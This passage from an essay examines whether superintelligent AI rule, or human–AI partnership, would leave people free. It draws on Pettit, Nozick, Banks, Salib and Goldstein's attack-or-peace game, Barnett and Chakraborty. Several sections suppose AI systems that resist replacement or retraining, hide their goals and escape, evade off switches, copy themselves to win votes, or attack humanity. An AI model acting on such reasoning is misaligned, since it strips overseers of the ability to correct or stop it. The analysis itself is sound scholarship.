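Republicans can answer that domination also damages people's standing. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence even if they felt no fear, because they would know they survived only because it let them. But the test is unreliable if it only measures how people feel. The inventor of Williamson's humanoids, who was happy after his brain surgery, would have passed it, and so would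 people under a hidden ruler, because they wouldn't know there was anyone to fear.

### Could the benefits be worth it?

Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Someone dying of cancer might well think a cure meets that standard. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would presumably prefer a kind master.

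Luck argues that nobody should want *maximal* freedom. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. If humanity's AI can't act against human interests, the aliens die, but if it can, it stops the attack. The second outcome is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have under a power that interferes only when it is right to.

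Luck's example supports an AI that stops people from killing others, like the night watchman, but not one that governs the baker for her own good. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only when it should. He claims only that the loss of freedom wouldn't by itself make the superintelligence's existence bad.

The case for paternalist rule goes back at least to Plato. He wanted philosophers to govern, partly because he thought a state, like a ship, should be steered by someone with the skill rather than by a vote of the passengers. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued more modestly that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have good reason to do. For example, a patient who wants to recover can take a doctor's pill without knowing how it works, as long as she can judge the doctor's record. This argument gives Alexander's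 view of government as a service a respectable philosophical basis.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but argues that it gets harder as the gap in ability grows. An AI that runs everything changes the conditions against which people would judge it, and it can shape the measures they use. If it reports that life expectancy in a city has risen by ten years, the residents may be able to check that, but they will find it much harder to check whether the city would have done as well if they had run it themselves, or whether the AI chose a measure that hides what they gave up for the extra years.

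The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed rule by wise guardians, arguing that no group of people had ever shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. A superintelligence might have both, so opponents of AI rule can't rely on this argument alone. They can also use David Estlund's point that it is a fallacy to conclude that someone should be the boss because they are an expert. A nutritionist may know better than his client what she should eat, but that doesn't entitle him to make her eat it.

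Many of the promised benefits also don't depend on AI rule. If an AI can discover a cancer drug while people keep the final say, the drug doesn't count in favour of giving up freedom. Only the extra good that an AI could do by overruling people counts. That could still be a lot if it prevented a nuclear war, but it is much less than the benefits supporters tend to list.

### An AI that people can switch off

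Sparrow's charge wouldn't apply to an AI that the residents could really switch off, because they would control it. His third premise excludes this case by adopting the common assumption that a superintelligence could outwit anyone who tried to limit its power. His argument therefore doesn't count against weaker systems, however useful they are.

Rost looks at a more favourable case, a superintelligence with a limited mandate that human institutions must renew periodically and may revoke. Even here, a right to override the AI is worth little if people lack the practical ability to use it. Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept being overridden:

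- It values accepting correction.
- Its design makes evasion impossible, whatever its abilities.
- It is too weak to evade the restriction, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.
- It works out for itself that keeping people's trust is worth the cost.

On Pettit's view, an AI that accepts correction because it values doing so, or because it has worked out that being trusted benefits it, resembles the considerate master, since the residents can switch it off because it lets them. They would have control over a superintelligence only if its design made it impossible for it to evade correction, and nobody has demonstrated such a design.

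A working off switch may not be enough to keep the residents free. If switching off the AI would also shut down the hospitals, the threat to do so is hardly credible. It also matters who holds the switch. If only the mayor does, the mayor may dominate the residents even though the AI doesn't.

### From slave to voter in nine steps

In "The Tale of the Slave," from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine being a slave whose condition improves step by step. He meant it as a criticism of the democratic state, but the same steps can also be used to judge how free people would be under different degrees of AI rule.

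| Case | Nozick's master | The AI of the second city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is cruel and follows his whims | Cuts off anyone's water when it likes |
| 2 | Punishes only breaches of stated rules | Publishes its rules and keeps to them |
| 3 | Shares things out by need and merit | Allots homes and hospital beds fairly |
| 4 | Demands three days' work a week | Leaves residents four days of their own |
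| 5 | Lets slaves work anywhere for three-sevenths of their wages, but can recall them and ban risky activities | Taxes wages and bans mountaineering |
| 6 | Lets all 10,000 slaves except you vote on what to take and forbid | Gives the vote to everyone but the baker |
| 7 | You may speak in their debates | The baker may speak |
| 8 | They count your vote if they are tied | They count hers if they are tied |
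| 9 | They count your vote with theirs | She votes like everyone else |

Nozick ends by asking which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. In *A Heap of Slavery* (2008), the philosopher Roderick Long takes the intended answer to be that none did. Long defends the tale against the charge that it works like the puzzle in which adding one pebble never turns a few pebbles into a heap. Each pebble makes the pile a little more like a heap, but on Long's reading, Nozick wants us to see that no step makes the slave any freer, because slavery does not depend on how kindly the master behaves.

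A single vote among 10,001 people is a small power. Even if the other 10,000 voted by tossing coins, they would tie, and so let her vote decide, less than 1% of the time. But republicans needn't accept that case 9 is slavery. They can say that the voter is free if she has an equal share in controlling the government and the law protects her basic liberties, such as speech and the choice of a job. Nozick mentions no such protection in his tale, where the other 10,000 voters may forbid her anything.

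When the ruler is an AI, the first five cases are all managed coexistence, since the AI decides alone. Case 2 still matters because residents who know the rules can at least plan around them. The political theorist Frank Lovett once argued that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people under them had no part in making them. But if the AI is the one enforcing its rules against itself, it can stop enforcing them.

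The residents start to vote in case 6, but management ends only when the AI can no longer cancel the vote. Nozick adds the condition that the slaves get a new master only if the old one can't take the power back. While the AI can still cancel the vote, the residents in cases 6 to 9 are living under case 5 with a more elaborate procedure. The AI could lose that ability at any of the later steps or at none. If it does, Nozick's original dispute about majorities and individuals remains.

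It would be hard to tell from outside whether people ruled by a kind AI had lost their freedom. Nozick points out that a master might let his slave decide any issue the master did not care about at all. An AI could likewise let residents decide every bus route and statue because it had no preference about them. Observers would learn little from seeing it respect a thousand such votes, and much more from how it responded to one vote against something it wanted.

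### Tocqueville's shepherd

Alexis de Tocqueville worried more about what kind rule does to people's characters. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a new kind of despotism that democratic nations might have to fear. An immense "tutelary", or guardian-like, power would look after people's pleasures and manage their affairs. It would be mild and thorough, and would rarely force anyone to act. Unlike a father's authority, which prepares children for adulthood, it would try to keep people in childhood. It would surround them with small, complicated rules until even the most energetic gave up, and the nation became a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd.

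Tocqueville thought this kind of rule could coexist with elections. Citizens would emerge from their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then go back to it. So giving people a vote or an off switch would not answer his objection. It could apply to President Claude, or even to ordinary delegation if people asked AI systems to make every difficult decision and lost the habit of making their own.

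This is partly a prediction, and it may be wrong. Modern welfare states look after people far more than any government Tocqueville knew, and their citizens still start businesses and quarrel with officials. But those citizens also hold jobs and offices in which other people depend on their judgement. An AI that took over those roles would remove much of their practice in using judgement. The AI could try to compensate by leaving some problems for people to solve, as a good teacher does. People might find this irritating if they knew that the AI could always do the work better and that they would never be left to manage on their own.

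### Who are the main characters?

Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) about the Culture of Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent Minds run the big ships and habitats. He compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children supposedly help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he gathers the armies and beats her himself, so the children hardly affect the outcome.

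In the novels, the Minds often use people as pawns, but Yudkowsky would object to them even in a society that forbade this. He expects that people would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around "to usurp the role of main character". He writes that humans need to be needed, and the Minds don't need them. He doesn't object to greater intelligence itself, and would like people to grow into Minds at a pace that suits them.

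Yudkowsky and Sparrow object to different things. Yudkowsky would design the first superintelligence to have no feelings or experiences, because a tool can't become the hero of the story. If that system could still overrule everyone, Sparrow's objection would still apply. Brilliant Minds with no power over people would not dominate them, but might still make their achievements seem pointless.

One commenter saw a problem with the plan for people to grow. Somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. To prevent this, the AI would have to limit how fast people could improve themselves, which would significantly restrict their freedom. Another answer to Yudkowsky is that most people already aren't main characters. The baker has never changed history, and she may care more about her customers and children than about whether a human or a Mind designs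 the next starship. His objection is stronger for people who build their lives around being the first to discover or achieve something.

### Are the Culture's citizens free?

Banks's *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes an invented society whose citizens are, on most counts, freer than any people who have ever lived. Nothing is compulsory. There is no money, so nobody needs an employer or a landlord. People live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and can change sex over about a year by wishing to. Manners take the place of laws, and the usual penalty for rudeness is not being invited to parties. Instead of prison, a machine called a slap-drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

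The Culture decides political questions by referendum. Anyone may call one on any issue, and each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. People can also leave. When the Culture went to war, the ships and habitats that opposed the war broke away, and many of their inhabitants never came back. Exit matters to republicans because nobody has much power over a person who can easily go elsewhere.

A defender of the Culture can reasonably say that if an actual citizen of a good democracy counts as free, the Culture's citizens do too. The democratic citizen's boss can make her life miserable, she can die of an illness at forty, and she has only a tiny say in choosing a government that can imprison her. One of Yudkowsky's commenters adds that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors of their own species, who have wrecked many human societies.

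Parts of Banks's notes also support the view that kind rule is a loss of freedom. Humans aboard the great ships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Machines usually carry out and monitor the results of referendums. He writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour. Anyone who leaves for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with outsiders, supervises the move. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a forum post, goes further and describes the citizens as under absolute control, trapped in a "sugar bowl" they don't know they are in.

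We can't tell from the novels whether this control is safe, because Banks made the Minds kind, but we can use them to pose Sparrow's question precisely. Any citizen may call a ballot on any issue, which should include whether to remove the Minds from power. The citizens' freedom in Pettit's sense depends on what the Minds would do if that motion passed, even if, as a defender will probably say, it would lose because hardly anyone would want to live without them.

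## What partnership with AI would require

A vote to remove the Minds would protect the Culture's citizens only if the Minds had to obey the result. In a partnership, the Minds would have to obey it, and they would also have protections that the citizens couldn't remove by vote alone. The word "enfranchised" conflates two questions, whether AI systems get rights and whether people keep theirs once AI systems are stronger.

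Partnership would require people and AI systems to respect each other's rights. If people kept all their rights while AI systems had none, the arrangement would be ordinary delegation. Granting AI systems rights would not be enough either, since a parliament could let them own property next year and they could use their wealth to push people aside twenty years later. Writers on AI rights mostly discuss which rights people should grant, because only people can currently grant them. It is harder to say whether AI systems would later respect people's rights in return.

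Writers also disagree about the purpose of AI rights. Barnett (2025), in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, distinguishes protecting AI systems from harm, as the law protects children, from giving them legal autonomy. One reader objected that economic rights shift attention from the most vulnerable AI systems to the most powerful. This objection is good if the aim is to prevent suffering, but partnership depends mainly on the powerful systems because they are the ones that could take people's rights away.

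### The minimum conditions

Partnership requires at least two things:

1. Each side has standing that the other can't cancel at will.
2. Each side has a lasting reason to respect the other's standing.

The second city fails the first condition because its AI could cancel the residents' rights, even though it cares about them and so has a reason to respect them. Sparrow calls this kind of power domination. The other condition, having a reason to respect the other side, matters because no protection is perfect. Two countries with nuclear weapons may each be unable to subdue the other, but if one finds a way to destroy the other's missiles in an hour, peace will depend on whether that country still has something to gain from peace.

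The third city is a partnership if its court's orders take effect even when the losing side would rather ignore them, and if the losing side still expects to do better by staying in the arrangement than by wrecking the court. Neither condition requires votes, equality or consciousness. A Korean shipyard, for example, can sue a customer in London although it has no vote in Britain.

### What the law allows now

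Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that under current law AI systems have neither legal rights nor duties, however capable they are. The systems are the property of whoever creates them, and the owner may copy, alter or delete them.

Some American states have gone further and ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it. A 2025 Ohio bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, running companies or marrying. One argument for such laws is that they keep responsibility with people, so that a company can't escape a lawsuit by blaming its software.

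These laws rule out partnership only while legislators keep them in place. Giving legal rights to things that aren't human is also a much older practice than these laws. Corporations can make contracts, own property and sue, and the proposal for "A-corps" would use that legal form for AI agents. A company that an AI runs in practice, with a person's name on the documents, might already have many of these rights, although its human owners could still replace the AI.

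### A game in which both sides attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think current law is dangerous. A company that owns an AI sharing 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, so the AI has a reason to treat people in general as a threat.

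"AI Rights for Human Safety" models this as a game with two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. For humans, that includes switching off a misaligned AI or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
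| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

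The exact numbers don't matter, but their order does, and it rests on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
- Attacks destroy some of what there is to win.
- Attacking is better than waiting and having to defend.
- A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

The model also treats each side as a single rational player, and it covers only "moderately powerful" AI systems, which might win or lose a war against humanity. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were less than 3,000, there would be no dilemma, and peace might hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could fit the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

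Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted works better, at least with these numbers. Suppose the law limits how harshly humans can treat a peaceful AI, so that they get 3,500 from exploiting it and it keeps 1,500. The AI now prefers working for humans to fighting them. But if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling, which would leave them with 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and that would tempt it to attack. Humans also have to give something up every day to honor the right, so the AI has good reason to expect them to withdraw it.

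### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Contracts for small exchanges can work. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for an hour of computing time to use for its own goals. A promise not to attack would be useless, because whichever side won the war could abolish the court meant to enforce it.

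Without a court, even this trade is a small prisoner's dilemma, because whoever receives the other's goods first does best by giving nothing in return. With a court, a cheat has to pay damages and gains nothing, so both sides deliver. In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But a side can attack only once and can trade repeatedly, so after 1,667 trades it has earned 5,001, more than the attack would have brought.

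The other two rights support the contracts. Without property rights, the owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned. Without the right to sue for harm, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this with Portugal under the Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans once a debtor was in prison, so they became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants.

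The model is less forgiving about patience than the figure of 1,667 suggests. Suppose each side values a gain in the next round at a fraction $\delta$ of the same gain now. An endless series of trades is then worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but below this limit no number of rounds is enough. With one trade a day, the AI would have to discount the next year by less than about 20%. With one a week, the limit is about 3%. The discount also has to cover any risk that trade will stop. Bigger gains from each trade would relax the limit a great deal, so the argument needs valuable trade as well as frequent trade.

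Trade must also have no known end date. If both sides knew when people would have nothing left to sell, an AI close to that date would gain more from an attack than from the few remaining trades. People would foresee this and attack earlier, the AI would foresee that and attack earlier still, and by the same reasoning neither side would cooperate even on the first day.

Even when both sides gain from trade, war remains possible, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by fighting than by waiting. Rights make peace the better of two stable outcomes, but each side has to believe that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while AI systems are weak, because giving up the chance to exploit a weak AI is a sacrifice and so a believable sign of good faith.

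They weaken this argument in answering the worry that people could never take such rights back. If an AI did something terrible, they expect people to unite against sharing the world with AI systems, and they doubt that the rights would prevent this. This may reassure people, but an AI that reads the same passage learns that its standing lasts only until people are frightened enough to revoke it. Early rights of this kind give both sides a reason to cooperate, but people can still cancel the AI's standing.

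Evidence from outside the game also suggests that trade promotes peace. Religious violence has been less common in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all these traders were human, and none could expect to stop needing the others within a few years.

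### Shared law instead of shared values

Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI's goals conflict with people's and ask how the two could still live together. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his undergraduates what sort of future robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones. At a workshop the same week, about two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

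Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where she can earn a living, buy what she needs and walk home without being robbed. She doesn't look for one full of short, sickly people, or study surveys of what its citizens believe. In the same way, he thought, people should want robots that are productive and law-abiding, and shouldn't care much what the robots want as long as they get it by trading. In a later essay, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he attributed the fear of robots with foreign values to an old fear of strangers, which people have learned to manage through trade, contracts, law and treaties.

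Hanson switched his comparison from emigrating to retiring abroad for the case where robots are vastly more capable than people. People would have few skills to offer and would live on what they owned. He expected them to have a comfortable, though not central, place in a rich and strange world, provided the robots respected property.

A pensioner abroad has protections that this comparison leaves out. Her embassy may help her, and the locals have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI has no ageing parents and won't become human, so it lacks those reasons to protect people. The argument also depends on why a robot would be law-abiding. If it obeys the law because it values doing so, Hanson is relying on a shared value after all. If it obeys because it has nothing to gain from breaking the law, it will need watching whenever that might change.

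Barnett's proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) depends on AIs doing better by obeying the law than by breaking it. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear well before any of them could take over the world. If people can delete such an agent for wanting the wrong thing, it has a strong incentive to hide its goals and try to escape. An agent that can own property can instead pursue its goals openly. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft might get it imprisoned or switched off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it would do better to earn money and buy them.

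Barnett wants such rights alongside technical controls on AI systems. He also thinks people would lose little by granting them if alignment turns out to be easy, since an aligned AI could give its income to the people it cared about. He accepts that his argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he expects such systems to be rare.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* replied that whatever the law forbids, some AI systems will gain by breaking it. An AI with property can make more paperclips than one without, but an AI that can also start a pandemic might make more still, since AI systems don't fall ill. If an outbreak would double its wealth and the chance of getting caught were 40%, some AI systems would take the risk. Barnett answered that people mostly avoid fraud because it tends to fail, and that societies adapt when it starts to succeed. This answer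 works for crimes that a society survives, but a pandemic may leave too few people alive to adapt.

The commenter also objected that a bargain between unequal parties can amount to extortion. Salib and Goldstein give an example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% to each side, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99%, war is worth 79.2% to the AI and 0.8% to people, and people would be better off accepting a deal that left them 1%. Both sides would still prefer that deal to war, and a court could enforce it, so peaceful trade can continue while people's share shrinks almost to nothing.

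### When trade doesn't pay for dinner

Barnett's case for trade doesn't assume that people will earn good wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that wages might fall below what people need to live if AI can replace human workers at every task, including new ones.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because of comparative advantage, which let Freedonia gain from trade with a country that was worse at making everything. Similarly, an AI whose time was extremely valuable might pay people to do jobs it could do better itself, such as looking after its servers.

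The payment depends on how valuable the AI's time is. Suppose an AI can service 100 server racks an hour and a woman can service five. She could also do research, but only a two-hundredth as much as the AI. She is worse at both jobs but less far behind at servicing racks, so servicing racks is her comparative advantage. Food and shelter cost her $15 a day.

| | Machine time is scarce | Machine time is plentiful |
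|---|---|---|
| Research the machine could do in an hour | $1,000 | $20 |
| Research it loses by servicing one rack | $10 | $0.20 |
| Most it will pay her for an hour (five racks) | $50 | $1 |
| Most she can earn in a ten-hour day | $500 | $10 |

Comparative advantage holds in both columns. Even when machine time is plentiful, the machine gains by hiring her at any wage below a dollar an hour, and any wage above ten cents an hour pays her more than research would. But $10 a day doesn't cover her food and shelter, and competition from other people could push her wage lower still.

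In the plentiful case, the resources that keep her alive would also be more useful to the machine. Her $15 a day would pay for 45 minutes of machine time, enough to service 75 racks, while she services 50 in a day. If she owns the land that feeds her, an honest AI will offer to buy it, and a dishonest one has a reason to take it. Salib and Goldstein think an AI short of computer chips might employ people, who don't need chips to live, but an AI short of energy would have a reason to let them starve.

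Much therefore depends on how quickly machines become plentiful. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that even AI systems as capable as humans could do only so much at once, which would leave some work for people. A reply to it describes a scenario in which factories make 100 million robots a year, about as fast as they now make cars, and each robot costs a twentieth as much as a human worker. *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests that people may need income from something other than work.

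People might live on rent and dividends, as Hanson's retirees do. This could suit those who own land or shares, but it would leave everyone else dependent on public support when, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, governments would need them less. Living this way would also weaken the AI's reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone protects people only until they have sold those resources. After that, people would have money but nothing the AI wanted to buy.

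### Who enforces the judgment?

People who live off their property need courts to protect it. Salib and Goldstein mostly picture human judges, police and soldiers, who would keep enforcing the law out of habit and because breaking it brings penalties. Suppose the third city replaces them with AI systems because these are faster and take no bribes. The baker wins a case against an AI that has cut off her water. An AI judge orders the water restored, and an AI bailiff has to enforce the order against a system much like itself.

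The AI systems might enforce the order because it keeps their own property secure too. Hanson thought people could be safe for a long time if robots applied the same law to people as to each other. If an AI landlord let the bailiff ignore the baker's rights, it could not be sure the bailiff would respect its own.

History only partly supports this argument. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white settlers by lottery. The settlers' titles remained secure, because everyone could see who was a settler and who was Cherokee. The difference between humans and machines would be at least as easy to see, so AI systems could take people's property without making one another fear for their own.

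An AI from last year may soon be much weaker than this year's, so it may have a strong interest in the rule that the weak keep what they own. If AI systems differ greatly in ability and each expects newer ones to overtake it, many of them might defend humans' property rights to protect their own. But this works only if the older systems together are strong enough to make the newest one comply. They might also prefer a narrower rule that protects every AI and no humans, though they would be more nervous about excluding humans if the line between humans and AIs were harder to draw.

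People could instead keep some power to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a global off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than people. Neither has to be certain to work. In their first table, an AI that attacks peaceful humans gets a payoff of 5,000. If a switch has a chance $q$ of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing, the attack is worth $5{,}000(1-q)$ on average, which is less than the 3,000 the AI gets from peace once $q$ is above 40%.

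A switch like this would give people standing that doesn't depend on the AI's goodwill. But it deters only the AI. Humans would still get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking a peaceful AI, so the AI would need either its own deterrent or enough valuable trade to make people want to keep it around. Two sides that can ruin each other may keep the peace for decades, as the Cold War powers did, but a false alarm could quickly end it. The switch also protects people only while the AI can't disable it, and a much more capable system probably could.

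Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make no difference if an AI can win a war with little loss to itself and has nothing left to buy from people: "We are dead either way." They also think rights could make matters worse, because a moderately powerful AI might obey the law for years, use its earnings to become far more powerful, and then attack. They would reduce this risk by attaching duties to the rights. An AI would need human oversight to improve its own abilities, couldn't buy weapons or invest in political influence, and would have to keep records of how it used its computing power.

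Rights help make such duties enforceable, since an AI with a bank account has money to lose. Fines would have to depend on how much an offence helped the AI become ungovernable, even if it hadn't hurt anyone yet. People can detect offences and collect fines as long as they can read the AI's records and seize its account, so the duties work best before the time when people most need them.

### One person, ten thousand votes

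Voting rights might let each side defend its other rights, but they work badly when voters can copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein cite Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) on how easily software can be copied. Digital minds need no childhood, and their numbers can grow as fast as the hardware to run them, so population changes that would take people centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime.

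Suppose the third city has a million human voters and gives the vote to one AI. If the AI and all its copies double in number every week, they will have 1,048,576 votes after twenty weeks, which is a majority. Each step would be legal if every copy counted as a person. Elections would then depend on who had the most hardware. If it cost $100 to run a copy for long enough to register and vote, a majority would cost about $100 million, and a human with a friendly AI could buy it.

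The simplest way to stop AIs from gaining votes by copying themselves is to forbid unsupervised copying. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce freely, improve themselves or have broad privacy. Another option is to give all the copies of an AI a single vote. Salib and Goldstein observe that copies with the same goals act like one decision-maker if they can coordinate. But copies that have worked in different jobs for a year may want different things, and someone would have to decide when a copy had become a separate voter. An AI that wanted more votes could also retrain its copies to be just different enough to count as separate voters.

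The city could also give people and AI systems separate chambers instead of pooling their votes, and require both chambers to agree before anyone changed either side's basic rights. An AI would then gain nothing by copying itself, because its chamber would still have only one veto. The chambers might often deadlock, and someone would still have to enforce the veto, but neither side could take away the other's standing just by winning an election.

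AI systems may not need votes, though Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on this. They note that foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote still have enforceable contracts, and that few governments tax them heavily enough to make those contracts worthless, because doing so would drive away business that everyone gains from. The same reasoning could one day protect people in a city that AI voters controlled, but only while people offered something that heavy taxes would drive away.

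### A simulated partnership

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models partnership on mutualism, an ecological relationship in which two species each benefit from the other, as bees and flowers do. Such a relationship can turn into exploitation when conditions change. Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the exchange between people and AI systems fair and reversible.

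The simulation follows four quantities over time:

- $H$ is how well people are doing.
- $A$ is how far AI systems have developed.
- $G$ is the strength and legitimacy of governance.
- $C$ is the burden of conflict.

In one model, people ($H$) and AI systems ($A$) raise each other's levels, governance ($G$) restrains conflict ($C$), and built-in limits keep anything from growing forever. A coexistence index is high when $H$, $A$ and $G$ are all high and $C$ is under control. A domination index measures how far AI systems have pulled ahead of people and institutions.

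| | Coexistence | Domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Without governance, AI systems come to dominate. Too much governance prevents this, but it also stalls their development, keeps conflict higher than moderate governance does, and leaves the system slow to recover if something damages its institutions.

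Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance. About 52.5% of the runs ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7% in a state where neither side gained much. The outcome depended mostly on the starting level of AI development. The model usually reached coexistence from low or moderate levels and AI domination from high ones. This fits the common view that institutions are easier to build before AI systems become powerful.

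But the 52.5% is a share of the starting values in a grid, not the probability that partnership will succeed. A grid with more high starting values for AI would have given a lower figure. Chakraborty describes the simulations as illustrative and doesn't estimate their parameters from real societies. The equations already include the assumptions that mutual benefit helps both sides and that governance reduces conflict, so the results can show what follows from those assumptions but not that they are true.

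The finding about too much governance also depends partly on the scoring. The index counts AI development as good, so holding it back lowers the score even if nobody dominates anyone. A reader who cares only about keeping people in charge might prefer that outcome because its domination score is zero, although the extra conflict would count against it.

The larger mathematical model behind the simulation has a deeper problem. It defines a coexistence score $J$, which rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and falls with conflict. Society then moves according to

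$$\dot{x} = \nabla J(x)$$

where $x$ describes the state of society. In other words, it always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, so the score can never fall. This lets Chakraborty prove that, under certain conditions, society settles into a single stable equilibrium. But no one in these equations can choose to make coexistence worse for their own advantage. Salib and Goldstein's AI has that choice in every round, and whether it would ever take it is what people would most need to know before agreeing to a partnership.

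## Testing the criteria on hard cases

Chakraborty's coexistence score adds safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and other things into one number. A society can do well on one of these and badly on another, and people who argue about whether a future counts as AI rule are often looking at different ones. Eight criteria recur:

- Final say: who decides when people and AI systems want incompatible things? Williams defines handoverism this way, as giving an AI ultimate control over humanity's direction.
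- Reversibility: can people undo the arrangement? *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this a condition of permanent disempowerment.
- Consent: did people agree to it? It helps to make the power of Bales's basketball coach legitimate.
- Whose good it serves: Scott Alexander's case for handover, as Parekh describes it, rests on people's own interests.
- Enforceable standing: can people make the other side respect their rights? Salib and Goldstein rely on this, as does *Consider granting AIs freedom*.
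- Ability to leave: can people go somewhere the AI doesn't rule? Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, describes a peaceful coexistence based on living apart.
- Bargaining power: do people have anything the other side needs? Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on its loss.
- Knowledge: can people find out what situation they are in? Rost doubts that they could judge an AI that shapes the measures they use.

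Easy cases pass or fail nearly all of these together. Six harder ones pull them apart:

1. Lawful owners: AI systems with legal rights come to own almost everything by legal means, while people thrive.
2. Watchman: an AI forbids weapons of mass destruction and rival AIs, and nothing else.
3. Elected AI: voters can remove an AI president, but it persuades them so well that it always wins.
4. Hidden reserve: people live well inside limits that an AI has set, and don't know the limits exist.
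5. Human commanders: a few people command an AI that rules everyone else.
6. AI majority: AI systems have the vote and outnumber human voters.

| | Lawful owners | Watchman | Elected AI | Hidden reserve | Human commanders | AI majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say? | The AI owners | The AI on two matters | People, on paper | The AI | A few people | AI voters |
| Can people reverse it? | Only if the owners agree | No | On paper | No | Perhaps, if the commanders quarrel | Only with AI votes |
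| Did people consent? | To each sale, but not to the result | Perhaps | Yes, under the AI's influence | No | Most didn't | Perhaps, when they gave AIs the vote |
| Whose good does it serve? | The owners', though people do well | Mostly everyone's | Perhaps the voters' | People's, at least in effect | The commanders' | The majority's |
| Can people enforce their standing? | While the courts hold | Not against the AI | On paper | No | Most can't | Only if a majority can't repeal it |
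| Can they leave? | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Do they have bargaining power? | Little | Little over the bans | Their votes, in theory | None | Little | Whatever they own |
| Can they know? | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

"Perhaps" means that the answer depends on details the case doesn't specify. For example, whether citizens have somewhere else to go depends on whether the president governs one country or the whole world.

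### Owning almost everything by legal means

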